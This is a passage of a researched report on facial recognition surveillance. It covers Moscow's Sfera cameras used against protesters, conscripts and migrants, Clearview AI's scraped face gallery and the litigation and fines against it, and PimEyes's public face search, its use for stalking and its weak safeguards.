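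The judges weighed the intrusion against the offence. They considered searching for a face in existing pictures highly intrusive and said it needs strong justification, with live facial recognition needing the strongest. Glukhin's data deserved extra protection because it revealed his political opinions, while the offence was a minor one that Russian law did not class as criminal. The judges added that using the technology on peaceful protesters could discourage others from speaking or demonstrating. They concluded that neither the identification nor the arrest met a "pressing social need".

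The judgment does not prohibit police from using facial recognition. The judges wrote that fighting crime depends heavily on modern techniques, and they declined to decide whether the technology is justified in general. Police looking for a murderer could probably pass the test that Moscow failed. That seems a sensible limit, although the judgment leaves open how serious an offence has to be.

The Court awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 for legal costs, but his victory did little for people in Moscow. Russia had stopped communicating with the Court in March 2022 and ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September that year, so the Court can judge only what Russia did before that date. The ruling is more useful as a precedent in the 46 countries that remain in the Council of Europe, including Britain, whose courts have considered live facial recognition by the police.

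Other protesters' cases suggest that Glukhin's was not unusual. OVD-Info counted 219 detentions in 2018 that police made after a protest had ended, and found that the practice became widespread from 2020. Police took people from workplaces, university classes and, in one case, a school lesson. OVD-Info attributes the increase to facial recognition and better monitoring of social media, but it had to infer this because police usually write in their reports only that an officer "identified" the person.

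Sfera also flagged a reporter in the metro after matching his face to a social media picture of him covering an anti-war protest months earlier, according to Biometric Update, which cited the International Press Institute. Police held him for several hours.

### Conscripts and migrants

The first reports that Moscow was using the cameras to find men for the army came within weeks of Russia's exit from the Convention. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) cited reports that, in about a month, police detained at least seven men whom the system had flagged as draft dodgers. Moscow's chief enlistment officer, Maxim Loktev, confirmed the practice in April 2023, according to Meduza's *Moscow chief draft officer says authorities using facial recognition cameras* (2023). He said that many conscripts do not live at their registered address and so never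 receive a summons by hand, and that the cameras helped to find where they really lived.

By 2025 the watchlist apparently included men who had used their legal right to challenge their call-up in court. Oleg Filatchev, head of the rights group Civil Alliance of Russia, told The Moscow Times (2025) that enlistment offices flag these men in government databases as if they were evading the draft. The cameras can then pick them out automatically. Police detained one of Filatchev's clients, aged 19, in the metro and took him to a conscription centre where about 20 other young men were reportedly in the same position. If Filatchev is right, more accurate software would not have helped his client, because the system identified him correctly and the error was in the watchlist.

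The cameras are hard to avoid in a city that depends on its metro. An AFP report in the Kyiv Post described a young bank worker who stayed off the metro for weeks. One evening in late 2024, heavy traffic made him take it to visit his mother. Two officers boarded his carriage at the next station and detained him, and within three days he was in a military unit. The European Union's asylum agency reported that cameras had identified most of the men detained in the 2025 draft raids.

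The raids continued in October 2026, but police were also using simpler methods, so not every detention in the metro can be attributed to the cameras. The Moscow Times' *В Москве начались облавы на призывников для «экспресс-отправки» в армию* (2026) describes officers stopping young men at metro stations, checking their passports and making them unlock their phones to show their accounts on a government website.

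Migrants have become another target. In August 2026 police detained about 140 foreigners in the metro within a few hours. The interior ministry credited the "newest technology", according to Радио Азаттык's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов*, and Аргументы Недели's *Благодаря электронной системе распознавания лиц в московском метро за несколько часов задержали* (2026) identified that technology as facial recognition. Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said the same month that 11 other regions were adopting the capital's biometric system for controlling migrants' entry and movements, according to Москва 24's *Собянин* (2026).

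### The claims about crime

The authorities have defended the cameras as a way of catching criminals since the first trials, when the city claimed to have caught more than 200 wanted people in under two years (The Moscow Times, 2019). In August 2026 Sobyanin, then heading the ruling party's list of election candidates, said that Sfera, which now operates in 60 regions, had led to the detention of over 30,000 people on the federal wanted list in a year (Вести.ru's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*). In November he told Vladimir Putin that video surveillance with facial recognition had reduced crime in Moscow, including thefts, robberies and car thefts, "tens of times", and Putin agreed that it helped a lot (Lenta.ru's *Путин объяснил снижение преступности в Москве*, 2026).

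The first claim is plausible. A network this large, with cameras at places most people have to pass through, should find many wanted people. Thirty thousand arrests a year is about 82 a day across the 60 regions. But the arrest count does not show how many people the police would have caught without the cameras. Sobyanin called everyone arrested a criminal without giving a breakdown by offence.

The claim that cameras cut crime to a small fraction of its former level deserves much less trust. Sobyanin offered no data or comparison with similar cities that lacked the technology. Car theft has also fallen sharply in countries without such cameras, as manufacturers fitted better locks and immobilisers. In August he had given the police most of the credit for the fall in crime, and said they could not have managed without the technology.

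A count of false alerts is also missing, so nobody outside the system can tell how many innocent passengers it flags for each suspect it detects. In July 2021 the metro system detected 221 wanted suspects by the official count, or about seven a day. If it scanned 5 million faces a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would produce five false alerts a day, almost as many as correct ones. At one in 100,000, it would produce 50 a day, or about seven for each suspect detected.

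In an August 2020 survey by the Levada Centre, an independent pollster, about half of Muscovites approved of facial recognition and said it helped to fight crime. The police had not yet begun using the cameras to find conscripts.

Finding missing people is probably the use that fewest people would object to, and Russian law lists it among the purposes of police search operations. But Sobyanin did not say how many missing people had been found in either of his 2026 claims, as Вести.ru and Lenta.ru reported them.

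## Clearview AI and the scraped photographs sold to police

American police forces used to search mostly mugshots and, in some states, driving licence photographs. Clearview AI, a New York start-up, offered them a much larger gallery of pictures that people had put on the internet. Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded the company in 2017. Few people outside law enforcement had heard of it until January 2020, when Kashmir Hill described it in *The New York Times*.

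### What an officer sees

Clearview searches as much of the public web as it can copy, whereas FindFace searched one social network. Its crawler programs find photographs of faces and save them with some accompanying data, according to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), a British ruling discussed below. The software computes a faceprint for every face and adds it to the gallery. An officer can upload a still from a security camera and get back a report of the most similar faces.

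The report does not have to include a name, because the pictures link to the pages they came from, such as a LinkedIn profile or a church newsletter. Judge Hamilton noted in *In re Clearview AI* (2026), a Seventh Circuit ruling, that a search can reveal someone's relationships, politics and religion as well as their identity. People who have never posted a picture of themselves can still be in the gallery, because a friend or a local newspaper may have posted one.

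Clearview's gallery held 3 billion images in early 2020 and about 10 billion by October 2021, according to the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2025). It reached 40 billion in November 2023, according to *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database*, on the trade site Biometric Update. The site's company profile, *Clearview AI*, now gives more than 70 billion, or over eight images for every person alive. At Face ID's advertised error rate of one in a million, a search of 70 billion images would return about 70,000 false matches.

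Clearview had 3,100 law enforcement clients in the United States by March 2022, including the FBI, according to IAPP (2022), an association of privacy professionals. Ton-That said in 2024 that police had run 2 million searches, double the total about a year earlier (Biometric Update, *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*). ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026) reports a February agreement with the border agency, in addition to a $9.2 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, which serves Native American tribes, had been using Clearview for months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*). Police at Nashville's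 airport have had it since May 2020, according to Pipitone, in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*. Abroad, 18 Ukrainian government agencies had used it by late 2023 and had identified more than 230,000 Russian soldiers.

Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (September 2026) that the company is also testing a tool that starts from a face match and searches the web for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts. An officer can already do this by hand, but the time it takes discourages idle searches.

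### The case for the company

Clearview's defenders have some strong examples. In 2019 an American federal agent was trying to identify a man in photographs of child sexual abuse. The man wasn't in the databases investigators normally search. Clearview found his face in the background of a stranger's Instagram picture, behind the counter of a workout supplement stall. Hill, who reported the case, wrote that the man was later sentenced to 35 years in prison. Officers also told Hill they had used the app to help solve murders.

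The software can help defendants too. A Florida man charged with vehicular homicide after a crash that killed his friend said he had been the passenger. A passer-by had pulled him from the car, but the police had not taken the witness's name. Hill reported in 2022 that the man's lawyer found the witness by using Clearview on police body camera footage, and that prosecutors dropped the charge.

Limiting police to searches for serious crimes, with a judge's permission, would prevent many abuses. It wouldn't remove the main objection, which is that Clearview's gallery includes people whom nobody suspects of anything. Clearview found the man behind the counter because he was in that gallery, and he wouldn't have been in one limited to suspects. A gallery that can be used to identify someone like him has to contain nearly everyone else as well.

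Clearview's legal defence begins with the fact that the photographs were on public web pages, which Google also copies and indexes. Clearview hired Floyd Abrams, a well-known First Amendment lawyer, to argue that the Constitution protects its right to collect public information, analyse it and tell customers the result. This is a serious argument, because in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech, and struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions.

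Two Illinois judges rejected Clearview's First Amendment argument, one in a state court in August 2021 and the other, Sharon Johnson Coleman, in the federal court in Chicago in February 2022. Both accepted that the First Amendment had some bearing on what Clearview does. But they treated computing a faceprint as conduct that is only partly speech, so BIPA, the Illinois consent law, had to pass a less demanding test. The law needed to serve an important public purpose unrelated to suppressing speech, without restricting more speech than necessary. They held that it passed because people cannot change their faces if they lose control of their faceprints, and because the law leaves Clearview free to collect and display the photographs.

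That distinction seems right. A newspaper can print a picture of a crowd without measuring everyone in it, and posting a photograph does not publish a faceprint. But both judges decided only whether the lawsuits could go ahead. The state case then settled and the federal one has never reached trial, so the free-speech question could still come before a higher court.

### Searches for private reasons

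Before Clearview sold mainly to police, it gave the app to people it hoped would invest or help. In the best-known case, which Hill reported in March 2020, John Catsimatidis, the billionaire owner of a New York grocery chain, saw his daughter in a restaurant with a man he did not recognise. He asked a waiter to photograph the man, and the app identified him within moments. Catsimatidis said he wanted to make sure the man wasn't a charlatan. Fortune (2021) summed up that year's revelations as showing that private individuals had used the app "to spy on others". People who later sued Clearview alleged that it had also given access to political allies, including members of Congress.

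Private companies also had accounts. Fortune (2020) named Walmart and the NBA among past clients. It also reported that Apple had removed Clearview's app for breaking Apple's rules. Clearview had distributed the app through a programme meant for apps that companies give their own staff.

Police officers could get free trials of Clearview's app, sometimes without their chiefs knowing. BuzzFeed News published a 2019 email in which Clearview encouraged a Wisconsin officer to try the app on friends, family and celebrities. The company now says that its results are leads for investigators to check, that officers must enter a case number and crime type before searching, and that a supervisor can review every search. In 2022 it advertised "enhanced compliance tools" for American police, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images*.

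In 2024, a police officer in Evansville, Indiana, met the case number requirement for personal searches by entering the numbers of real cases. His department discovered this during an audit, which found that he was running far more searches than his police work could explain and that many of the pictures he searched came from social media instead of security cameras. The chief recommended firing him, and he resigned.

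The audit log worked in Evansville, and it is better than the Moscow system, whose insiders sold searches to strangers. But this officer was easy to catch because he searched so often. An officer who looked up one woman once, under a real case number, would leave almost nothing unusual in the log. The number of officers caught is therefore a poor guide to how many misuse the app. A department could catch more of them by checking a random sample of searches, including the uploaded pictures, against the case files.

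### The ACLU's settlement

The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under BIPA in May 2020 and settled two years later. Clearview accepted a permanent, nationwide ban on giving private companies and individuals access to its gallery, except where BIPA allows it. It also agreed to stop giving free trials to individual police officers without their employers' approval.

Illinois got additional protections. Clearview had to let the state's residents opt out of its search results, and it agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. BIPA alone could not have stopped police from using Clearview, because it exempts government agencies. But the sales ban ends in May 2027, and the opt-out only helps people who have heard of Clearview and send it a photograph, which it uses to find the faces to block.

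The settlement is the most effective thing any court or regulator has done about Clearview. Hamilton wrote that the company's only customers since then, if not earlier, have been government agencies and their contractors. Private individuals like Catsimatidis should no longer be able to get an account. But the settlement left the gallery of photographs in place, and police outside Illinois kept their access.

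### A stake in the company

Eleven other lawsuits became a single federal class action before Judge Coleman, on behalf of everyone in the country whose face was in Clearview's gallery. Clearview could not afford to pay the class. BIPA damages for the Illinois claims alone could have been many times what the company could pay, and some creditors would have been paid before the class. So the two sides agreed to give the class a share of whatever Clearview turned out to be worth.

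The share was 23% as of September 2023. Class members would have had a right to a sum of money equal to the value of a 23% stake, but would not have become shareholders or had votes. Their percentage would have fallen, like the founders' own, if Clearview issued new shares to investors. For example, if new shares increased the total by a quarter, the 23% would become 18.4%.

The class could be paid in four ways. Clearview could go public, or it could merge or sell itself. If neither happened, a retired judge acting as "settlement master" could sell the class's right to an outside investor. Until 30 September 2027, he could instead demand cash equal to 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval.

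The Northern District of Illinois valued the stake at $51.75 million, based on a January 2024 estimate that Clearview was worth $225 million. Lawyers' fees would take 39.1%, leaving about $31.5 million. Each claimant from Illinois would get ten shares of that, each claimant from California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one, because the states' laws gave them claims of different strength. If a million people claimed, including 100,000 from Illinois and 300,000 from the other three states, each Illinois claimant would receive about $102, each claimant from the other three states $51, and everyone else $10. They would receive these amounts only if the stake kept its value and somebody paid for it.

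A bipartisan group of state attorneys general objected to the deal because it did nothing to stop Clearview from using the faces. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reported that they wanted a court order to stop this, or at least a nationwide opt-out. Public Citizen, a consumer group that fought the settlement on appeal, complained that it required people to endorse the activity they were suing over, because their compensation would be worth more if Clearview sold more searches. None of the eight people who originally represented the class would accept the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four who did.

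Judge Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025, but on 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit threw out the approval because of how the settlement divided the money. Every representative who agreed to it came from one of the four favoured states, so nobody had bargained for the people who would get one share. The court did not rely on the attorneys general's objection. Hamilton thought that Clearview would never have agreed to give up its business, and that a trial might have used up its money before it paid anyone. He also accepted that a stake of uncertain value can be a fair settlement. The case is back in the trial court, and any new settlement can have different terms.

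The appeal judges were probably right that the settlement was close to the most money the class could get, but it is a strange remedy for people who want to be left out of the gallery. It also exposes a weakness in laws that rely on damages. The threat of damages frightened Facebook, which had billions of dollars to lose, but a start-up that could never pay the full amount has much less to fear from a larger claim.

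### Why a faceprint gets special protection in Europe

Article 9 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, prohibits the use of certain sensitive information, called special-category data, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Special-category data includes information about health, religion and political opinions, and biometric data used to identify a particular person.

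Under the regulation's preamble, a photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it with technical means that can identify or authenticate a person. Article 9 therefore covers the faceprint that Clearview computes from a holiday picture on a public web page, but not the picture itself. This avoids the dispute that Facebook had with its users in Illinois over whether a template made from a photograph counted as biometric.

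The most obvious exception is explicit consent, which Clearview does not have. The exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves does not fit well either, because people who post a picture publish the picture, not a faceprint, and someone else posted many of the pictures. Clearview also needs the ordinary legal basis required for using any personal data. France's regulator rejected Clearview's claim to a legitimate business interest, partly because people who put photographs online do not expect them to be in a face search engine for police.

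### Fines that nobody has collected

Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* reports that the organisation and other groups complained to regulators in five jurisdictions in 2021, and that all of the regulators found Clearview's conduct illegal. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, the GDPR's maximum for businesses with worldwide sales under €500 million. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had ignored its order to stop, and the Netherlands fined the company €30.5 million in 2024. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts the European total at about €100 million.

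According to CyberInsider, Clearview has not paid its fines or stopped processing Europeans' data, and it appealed only in Britain. The company says the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the European Union.

The regulators disagree because of Article 3, which extends the GDPR to foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Even if they are right, they need assets to seize to collect their fines, and Clearview has no European bank account to freeze. American courts do not generally enforce another country's fines. Many states have adopted a model law that lets creditors collect on foreign court judgments, but that law specifically excludes fines and penalties. *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article by Vlačihová from June 2026, concludes that the Clearview case is a test of GDPR enforcement and that the test is going badly.

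European regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers than with the company itself. Sweden fined its police authority 2.5 million kronor in 2021 after officers used Clearview without permission. A police force cannot ignore its national regulator, so this kind of enforcement can stop a country's police from using Clearview. However, it cannot remove that country's citizens from the gallery, and police elsewhere can still search for them.

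### The British case

Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In May 2022 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview £7,552,800 (Clifford Chance, 2025). The ICO also served an enforcement notice that would require Clearview to delete British residents' data and stop collecting more. Clearview appealed, and the courts have since been considering whether the ICO had any power over the company.

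Clearview won the first round in October 2023. *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, from the London barristers' chambers 11KBW, explains that the First-tier Tribunal found Clearview's work to be within the GDPR's territorial scope (the places and people the regulation reaches) but outside its material scope (the kinds of activity it covers). Clearview sold to foreign police and security agencies, and the tribunal thought British data protection law should not reach what foreign states do.

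Three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025. They held that the exemption for state activities does not extend to a private company merely because its customers are governments. They also read "monitoring" broadly, so that it can include collecting, sorting and storing people's data by machine if someone may later use it to profile them, even if no human is watching. They added that a company can come under the GDPR because its work relates to its customers' monitoring. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) welcomed this as confirmation that a company cannot escape the law by being based abroad. The ICO later noted that Clearview had obtained permission to appeal again.

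The Court of Appeal heard that case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes Clearview's three grounds using the written argument of Privacy International, which supports the ICO. The first is that Clearview does not itself monitor anyone's behaviour, the second is that its work does not relate to monitoring by its customers, and the third is that serving foreign states exempts it anyway. Privacy International says Clearview must win on the first ground and at least one of the others.

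The Upper Tribunal's reading fits Clearview's product better than the company's claim not to monitor anyone. The claim has some force, because a single search is more like looking someone up in a directory than following them around. But Clearview keeps adding new pictures of the same people, with links to where each one appeared, and a customer can use them to work out how somebody's life has changed over several years.

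Clearview has also argued that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. The claim is plausible because a faceprint does not record where its owner lives, so the company cannot simply pick out the British ones.

The Court of Appeal had not announced a decision by early December 2026. If Clearview loses, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which will consider whether the scraping broke the law and whether the fine was fair. More than four years after the ICO issued the fine, no British court has ruled on either question. If the ICO wins those arguments too, it will face the same problem as the Italians in collecting the money.

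### A criminal complaint in Austria

On 28 October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states create criminal penalties for breaking its rules, and Section 63 of Austria's data protection act does so for some violations. Noyb said executives could be personally liable and might go to jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

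A complaint is only a request for prosecutors to investigate, although some headlines said that Clearview was facing criminal charges. Prosecutors had not announced any charges by early December 2026. Even a conviction might not put anyone in prison, because countries usually extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places, and scraping public photographs to make faceprints is not a federal crime in the United States. A conviction would, however, make travelling to Europe risky for Clearview's executives, which the fines have not done.

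## PimEyes, a face search open to anyone

PimEyes sells face searches to anyone, while Clearview now sells only to government agencies and their contractors. Two graduates of a technical university in Wrocław, Poland, launched PimEyes in 2017 as a hobby project. German users can now run up to 75 searches a day for €32.90 a month, according to *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Köver, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

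### From a face to a name

PimEyes searches for a face and returns web pages where it finds a match, rather than a name. Its crawlers, like Clearview's, collect faces from across the web, including news sites, company pages, blogs and pornography sites. PimEyes stores each faceprint with the address of the page, though the company says it does not keep the picture. Anyone can see a blurred preview of the closest matches for free, but only subscribers can click through to the pages.

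The user then reads those pages to identify the person, which is often easy. CNN Business' *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool* describes a 2021 test in which a reporter traced her own selfie to her name in a few clicks. Journalists' portraits are all over the web, so that result proves little. She also searched for a friend in another line of work, with his consent, and one of the first results came from his website, whose address included his name.

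The company says it leaves out social media. In a 2021 article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Drew Harwell of *The Washington Post* found that pictures from those sites regularly turned up anyway. Harwell also spoke to a 40-year-old German who had uploaded a picture of himself taken 17 years earlier and got a link to a recent YouTube video of himself. Other results are badly wrong, and women who search for themselves often get pornographic pictures of someone who looks similar. The company's home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, advertises 99.5% accuracy in one place and 98% in another, without explaining what either figure measures.

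Giorgi Gobronidze, who owns PimEyes, now denies that it uses biometric data, although he told CNN in 2022 that it stored facial geometry, and its home page still advertises facial recognition. In Biometric Update's *Pimeyes' new tool will be able to search billions of faces* (2025), he says it compares "photographic indexes" of features such as shapes, colours, contrast and focal length. The company might escape the GDPR's special protection for faceprints if his account were true, but colours and focal length cannot connect a man of 23 on a train with the same man at 40 in a video.

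### Owners, prices and growth

In October 2018, PimEyes told visitors to its website to upload a photo of whomever they wanted to find, with Angelina Jolie and Donald Trump among the examples. News articles in June 2020 pointed out how useful this could be to stalkers. CNN Business found that by early July, PimEyes was instead inviting people to upload their own picture and protect their privacy.

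In 2020 PimEyes moved its legal address from Poland to the Seychelles, where its registered office was one room shared with several other businesses. It later moved to Belize. Gobronidze, a Georgian professor of security studies, bought the company in December 2021, and its address is now in Dubai. In *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*, a 2022 interview with netzpolitik.org, he said that half his motive was academic curiosity and that he had sold some real estate to pay for the purchase.

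PimEyes claimed a gallery of 100 million faces in 2018 and 900 million by 2020, according to LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2020), the data protection commissioner of a German state. Harwell still gave 900 million in 2021. Gobronidze put it at no more than 2.1 billion in 2022. By October 2023 the company reported nearly 3 billion faces and 118,000 searches a day, according to Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children's faces* (2023). Gobronidze's figure for 2025 was 3.5 billion, and the home page now claims more than 10 billion images. All these figures come from the company, which has changed what it counts, so the gallery may not have tripled in a year.

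In 2021 a subscription cost $29.99 a month for 25 searches a day. Customers now get three times as many for a similar price. The most expensive plan, which cost about €370 a month in 2022, has no daily limit and includes 500 alerts, each of which notifies the subscriber whenever the crawlers find a new picture of a chosen face.

### The evidence on stalking

Aaron DeVera, a security researcher in New York, told Harwell that PimEyes subscribers on 4chan, an anonymous message board, routinely offered to search for any face and post the results. Nearly all the photos were of women and girls. Some came from social media or dating profiles, and others were taken secretly.

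One thread from October 2020 contained a collage about a schoolteacher, with her classroom, driving licence, wedding announcement, house and home address. Harwell could not tell whether PimEyes had found all the pictures, or even whether they all showed the same woman. The teacher declined to comment. Netzpolitik.org also found at least one Telegram bot that offered PimEyes searches, and its users were mostly men trying to find women. Gobronidze said such bots were illegal and that his company had recently taken down five of them.

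The company's own enforcement is further evidence of misuse. In a 2022 interview, Gobronidze said that stalkers would never pay €370 a month for the top plan, but also that the plan had about 150 users and that he had recently banned 25 for suspicious activity. That is about a sixth of the plan's users, though some may only have been sharing an account. By October 2023 PimEyes had also banned more than 200 accounts for inappropriate searches of children's faces.

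People also use PimEyes to identify strangers for reasons other than sexual interest. A TikTok video exposed the identity of a cameraman at a Taylor Swift concert, apparently just for entertainment (Michigan Public, 2023). After two students connected smart glasses to face search in 2024, PimEyes received 53 enquiries in a month from people who wanted to link their own software to it, compared with seven in the whole previous year.

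In November 2022, the British privacy group Big Brother Watch announced a legal complaint arguing that PimEyes enabled stalking "on a scale previously unimaginable". The announcement explains convincingly how a stalker could learn a woman's name, workplace and neighbourhood, but it does not identify anyone who did so. The *Data Privacy Alert* (2024) from the Cook County State's Attorney, the prosecutor for the Chicago area, states as fact that people have used PimEyes for cyberstalking and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), but it also gives no case.

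None of these sources cites a court or police record of a stalker who used a face search engine. Gobronidze claims that there have been "zero cases" of crime through PimEyes, reasoning that he would hand over the information if police asked for it. This is weak evidence, because a victim seldom knows how a stalker found her, and police who already have a suspect may have no reason to ask PimEyes.

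Men are well documented to use PimEyes to search for women without their consent. Journalists' tests leave little doubt that such a search can lead to a name. Someone has very plausibly used that name to follow a woman home, but the public evidence does not establish this, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often it happens. The harassment of women through FindFace in Russia is better documented because outsiders published the messages.

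### Why victims and stalkers use the same search

PimEyes can help someone find intimate pictures of herself that a former partner has posted online, so that she can ask the websites to remove them. Gobronidze said that by the summer of 2025 the company had handled nearly 582,000 takedown requests that year, 58% of them successfully. He also said it received about 390 deletion requests a day, which would come to about 80,000 over the same period. The larger figure may include a separate request for each copy of a picture. Biometric Update confirmed that PimEyes works with two non-governmental organisations of the kind that fight problems such as revenge porn and human trafficking.

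People have also used PimEyes to find fugitives. Detectives uploaded an old mugshot of Richard Burrows, a child abuser who had been hiding from the British authorities for more than 27 years, and found a picture of him celebrating his retirement in Thailand. The investigative group Bellingcat found Daniela Klette, a fugitive member of the Red Army Faction, a German left-wing terrorist group, in photos of capoeira dance events in Berlin. Amateur investigators used PimEyes to identify people who had stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. One of them told Harwell that an early search led him to a suspect's ten-year-old mugshot. People who meet online can also use the software to check whether someone's profile picture shows another person.

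A woman might upload a portrait of herself to look for intimate pictures of her, and a former partner might upload the same portrait to find out where she works now. PimEyes returns the same pages to both, because nothing in the photograph shows who uploaded it.

PimEyes includes pornography sites in its searches so that people can find images of themselves posted without their consent, but this also lets an employer or neighbour discover that somebody once appeared in pornography. Rachel Thorn, a professor in Kyoto, tested this for CNN Business with a selfie sent to her by an acquaintance who had worked in the industry, and the search returned the pornographic pictures. When Thorn, who is transgender, searched for herself, the results included photos from before her transition.

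In netzpolitik.org's interview, Gobronidze conceded that PimEyes might in theory be stronger as a weapon than as a defence, but said that most of its users are women and that 90% of its first roughly 10,000 takedowns concerned revenge porn. Nobody outside the company has checked those figures. Even if they are correct, they do not show that PimEyes does more good than harm, because a small number of stalkers could do more damage than a much larger number of takedowns could repair.

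### What the safeguards would stop

PimEyes's main rule is that people may search only for themselves. Users accept it by ticking a box, and the company does not check whether they are telling the truth. Blackburn, a Republican US senator worried about people exposing the identities of immigration officers, wrote to Gobronidze to ask how he verified that users followed the rule (Blackburn, 2025). He had already told netzpolitik.org in 2022, "We don't know this and we don't check it." He also said that looking up his neighbour would not be a problem.

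The company ignores the rule by advertising on its home page to lawyers, private investigators and security teams, who need to find other people. The searches for Burrows and Klette would also have broken the rule.

PimEyes looks for suspicious patterns, such as 1,200 searches in a day or a man who uploads pictures of ten different women. Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes accused of "surveillance and stalking"* (2022) reports that it also watches for men who search only for women. This should catch some of the people who run searches for a whole forum. It would probably miss the more dangerous man who searches only for the one woman he is obsessed with, since his account would look much like that of a husband helping his wife. Having to pay may deter some casual users, and it leaves billing records for the police, but a stalker can avoid paying or leaving a billing record by asking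 a subscriber on a forum to search for him.

PimEyes could run a better check by asking the user for a live selfie and using verification, as a phone does, to confirm that it matches the uploaded photograph. Gobronidze objects that checking identities would turn PimEyes into a "data accumulating monster". But the site would not need a name or a passport for this, and could delete the selfie within seconds. This check would stop most searches for strangers, although a determined user might fool it with a fake video. It would also stop searches that find fugitives and missing people, unless PimEyes separately vetted the customers who run them. The main cost to the company would probably be lost business.

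Opting out is free but has the same drawbacks as Clearview's opt-out, and PimEyes also asks for a passport or similar document. When the Cook County State's Attorney examined the instructions, the site said the name on the document must stay visible, while its privacy policy said to hide everything except the face. The prosecutor advised people to hide the name.

PimEyes's opt-out failed Cher Scarlett, a software engineer in Washington state. She tried the site in February 2022 and found explicit pictures of herself from 17 years earlier, when, she said, people had coerced her into sexual acts on camera. Metz reports in *She thought a dark moment in her past was forgotten* that Scarlett asked to opt out in mid-March. PimEyes approved the request on 5 April, three days after she had described her experience publicly, and told her it had removed her results.

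On 19 May Metz searched for Scarlett with her permission. A recent photo brought up only two visible results, both harmless. But a photo from 2005, the same one Scarlett said she had submitted with her opt-out, brought up numerous explicit images. Gobronidze explained that the company blocks the addresses of similar-looking photos, which can leave others in the gallery, and that its crawlers may later find new copies. An opt-out may therefore hide someone from a person who has only a recent photo, but it is much less reliable against a former partner who has many old ones.

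Alerts are useful to a victim whose pictures keep reappearing, but equally useful to a stalker, who can wait for his target's photo to appear on a new employer's website. As a safeguard, they help only people who pay, and they don't stop anyone else from searching.

The block on children's faces is stronger than the other measures because it does not depend on the user's honesty. Since October 2023, software has estimated the age of the person in an uploaded photo and refused the search if the person appears to be a child. Big Brother Watch had earlier cited an investigation by The Intercept, an American news site, in which searches for children returned images that PimEyes labelled "potentially explicit". The age check does not protect adults, and the company admitted that it was less accurate for teenagers. Tests by *The New York Times* found that whether it worked also depended on the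 angle of the photo. It probably stops most searches for young children. It also stops parents from looking for pictures of their own children, although approved human rights organisations can still search for children.

### Complaints in Germany, Britain and Illinois

Stefan Brink, then data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, opened proceedings against PimEyes in May 2021. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Gesichtserkennung* (2021) announced he had asked the company what legal basis it had for storing biometric data and given it four weeks to reply. He was still waiting a year later. Gobronidze said that his lawyers had received nothing and that he would happily answer. By 2025 the case was on hold.

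Hamburg's regulator took longer and achieved just as little. Matthias Marx, a spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, complained to it in July 2020. *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026), on the club's website, reports that the regulator closed the case in November 2025. It considered PimEyes's conduct unlawful but only sent the company an "information letter", because PimEyes appeared to be in Dubai and did not answer enquiries.

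Marx sued the regulator on 30 April 2026 with the support of noyb, the Austrian group behind the criminal complaint against Clearview. noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes* argues that the regulator could freeze the company's money in Europe, order its service providers to delete data, or act against Gobronidze personally. These suggestions are sensible because a subscription website needs hosting and a way to take payments, even if its office is only a letterbox. If Marx wins, the regulator will have to reconsider his complaint. Meanwhile, PimEyes remains open to German customers despite a newer EU ban on scraping faces.

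The British case ended more quickly. Big Brother Watch sent its complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office in September 2022, two months before announcing it. ICO (2023), a reply to a freedom of information request, records that the regulator opened a case on Carribex Ltd, the company then trading as PimEyes. The ICO decided not to investigate formally and closed the case on 23 March 2023 with "no further action". It withheld its reasons because another country's regulator was still investigating.

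That decision is hard to reconcile with the £7.5 million fine the same regulator had imposed on Clearview ten months earlier. Both companies built galleries from strangers' photographs, but only PimEyes let anybody search them. Gobronidze later told Blackburn that authorities had found no violations of data protection law. The regulator had closed its case without a formal investigation, so the decision is weak support for that claim, and Hamburg has since reached the opposite conclusion.

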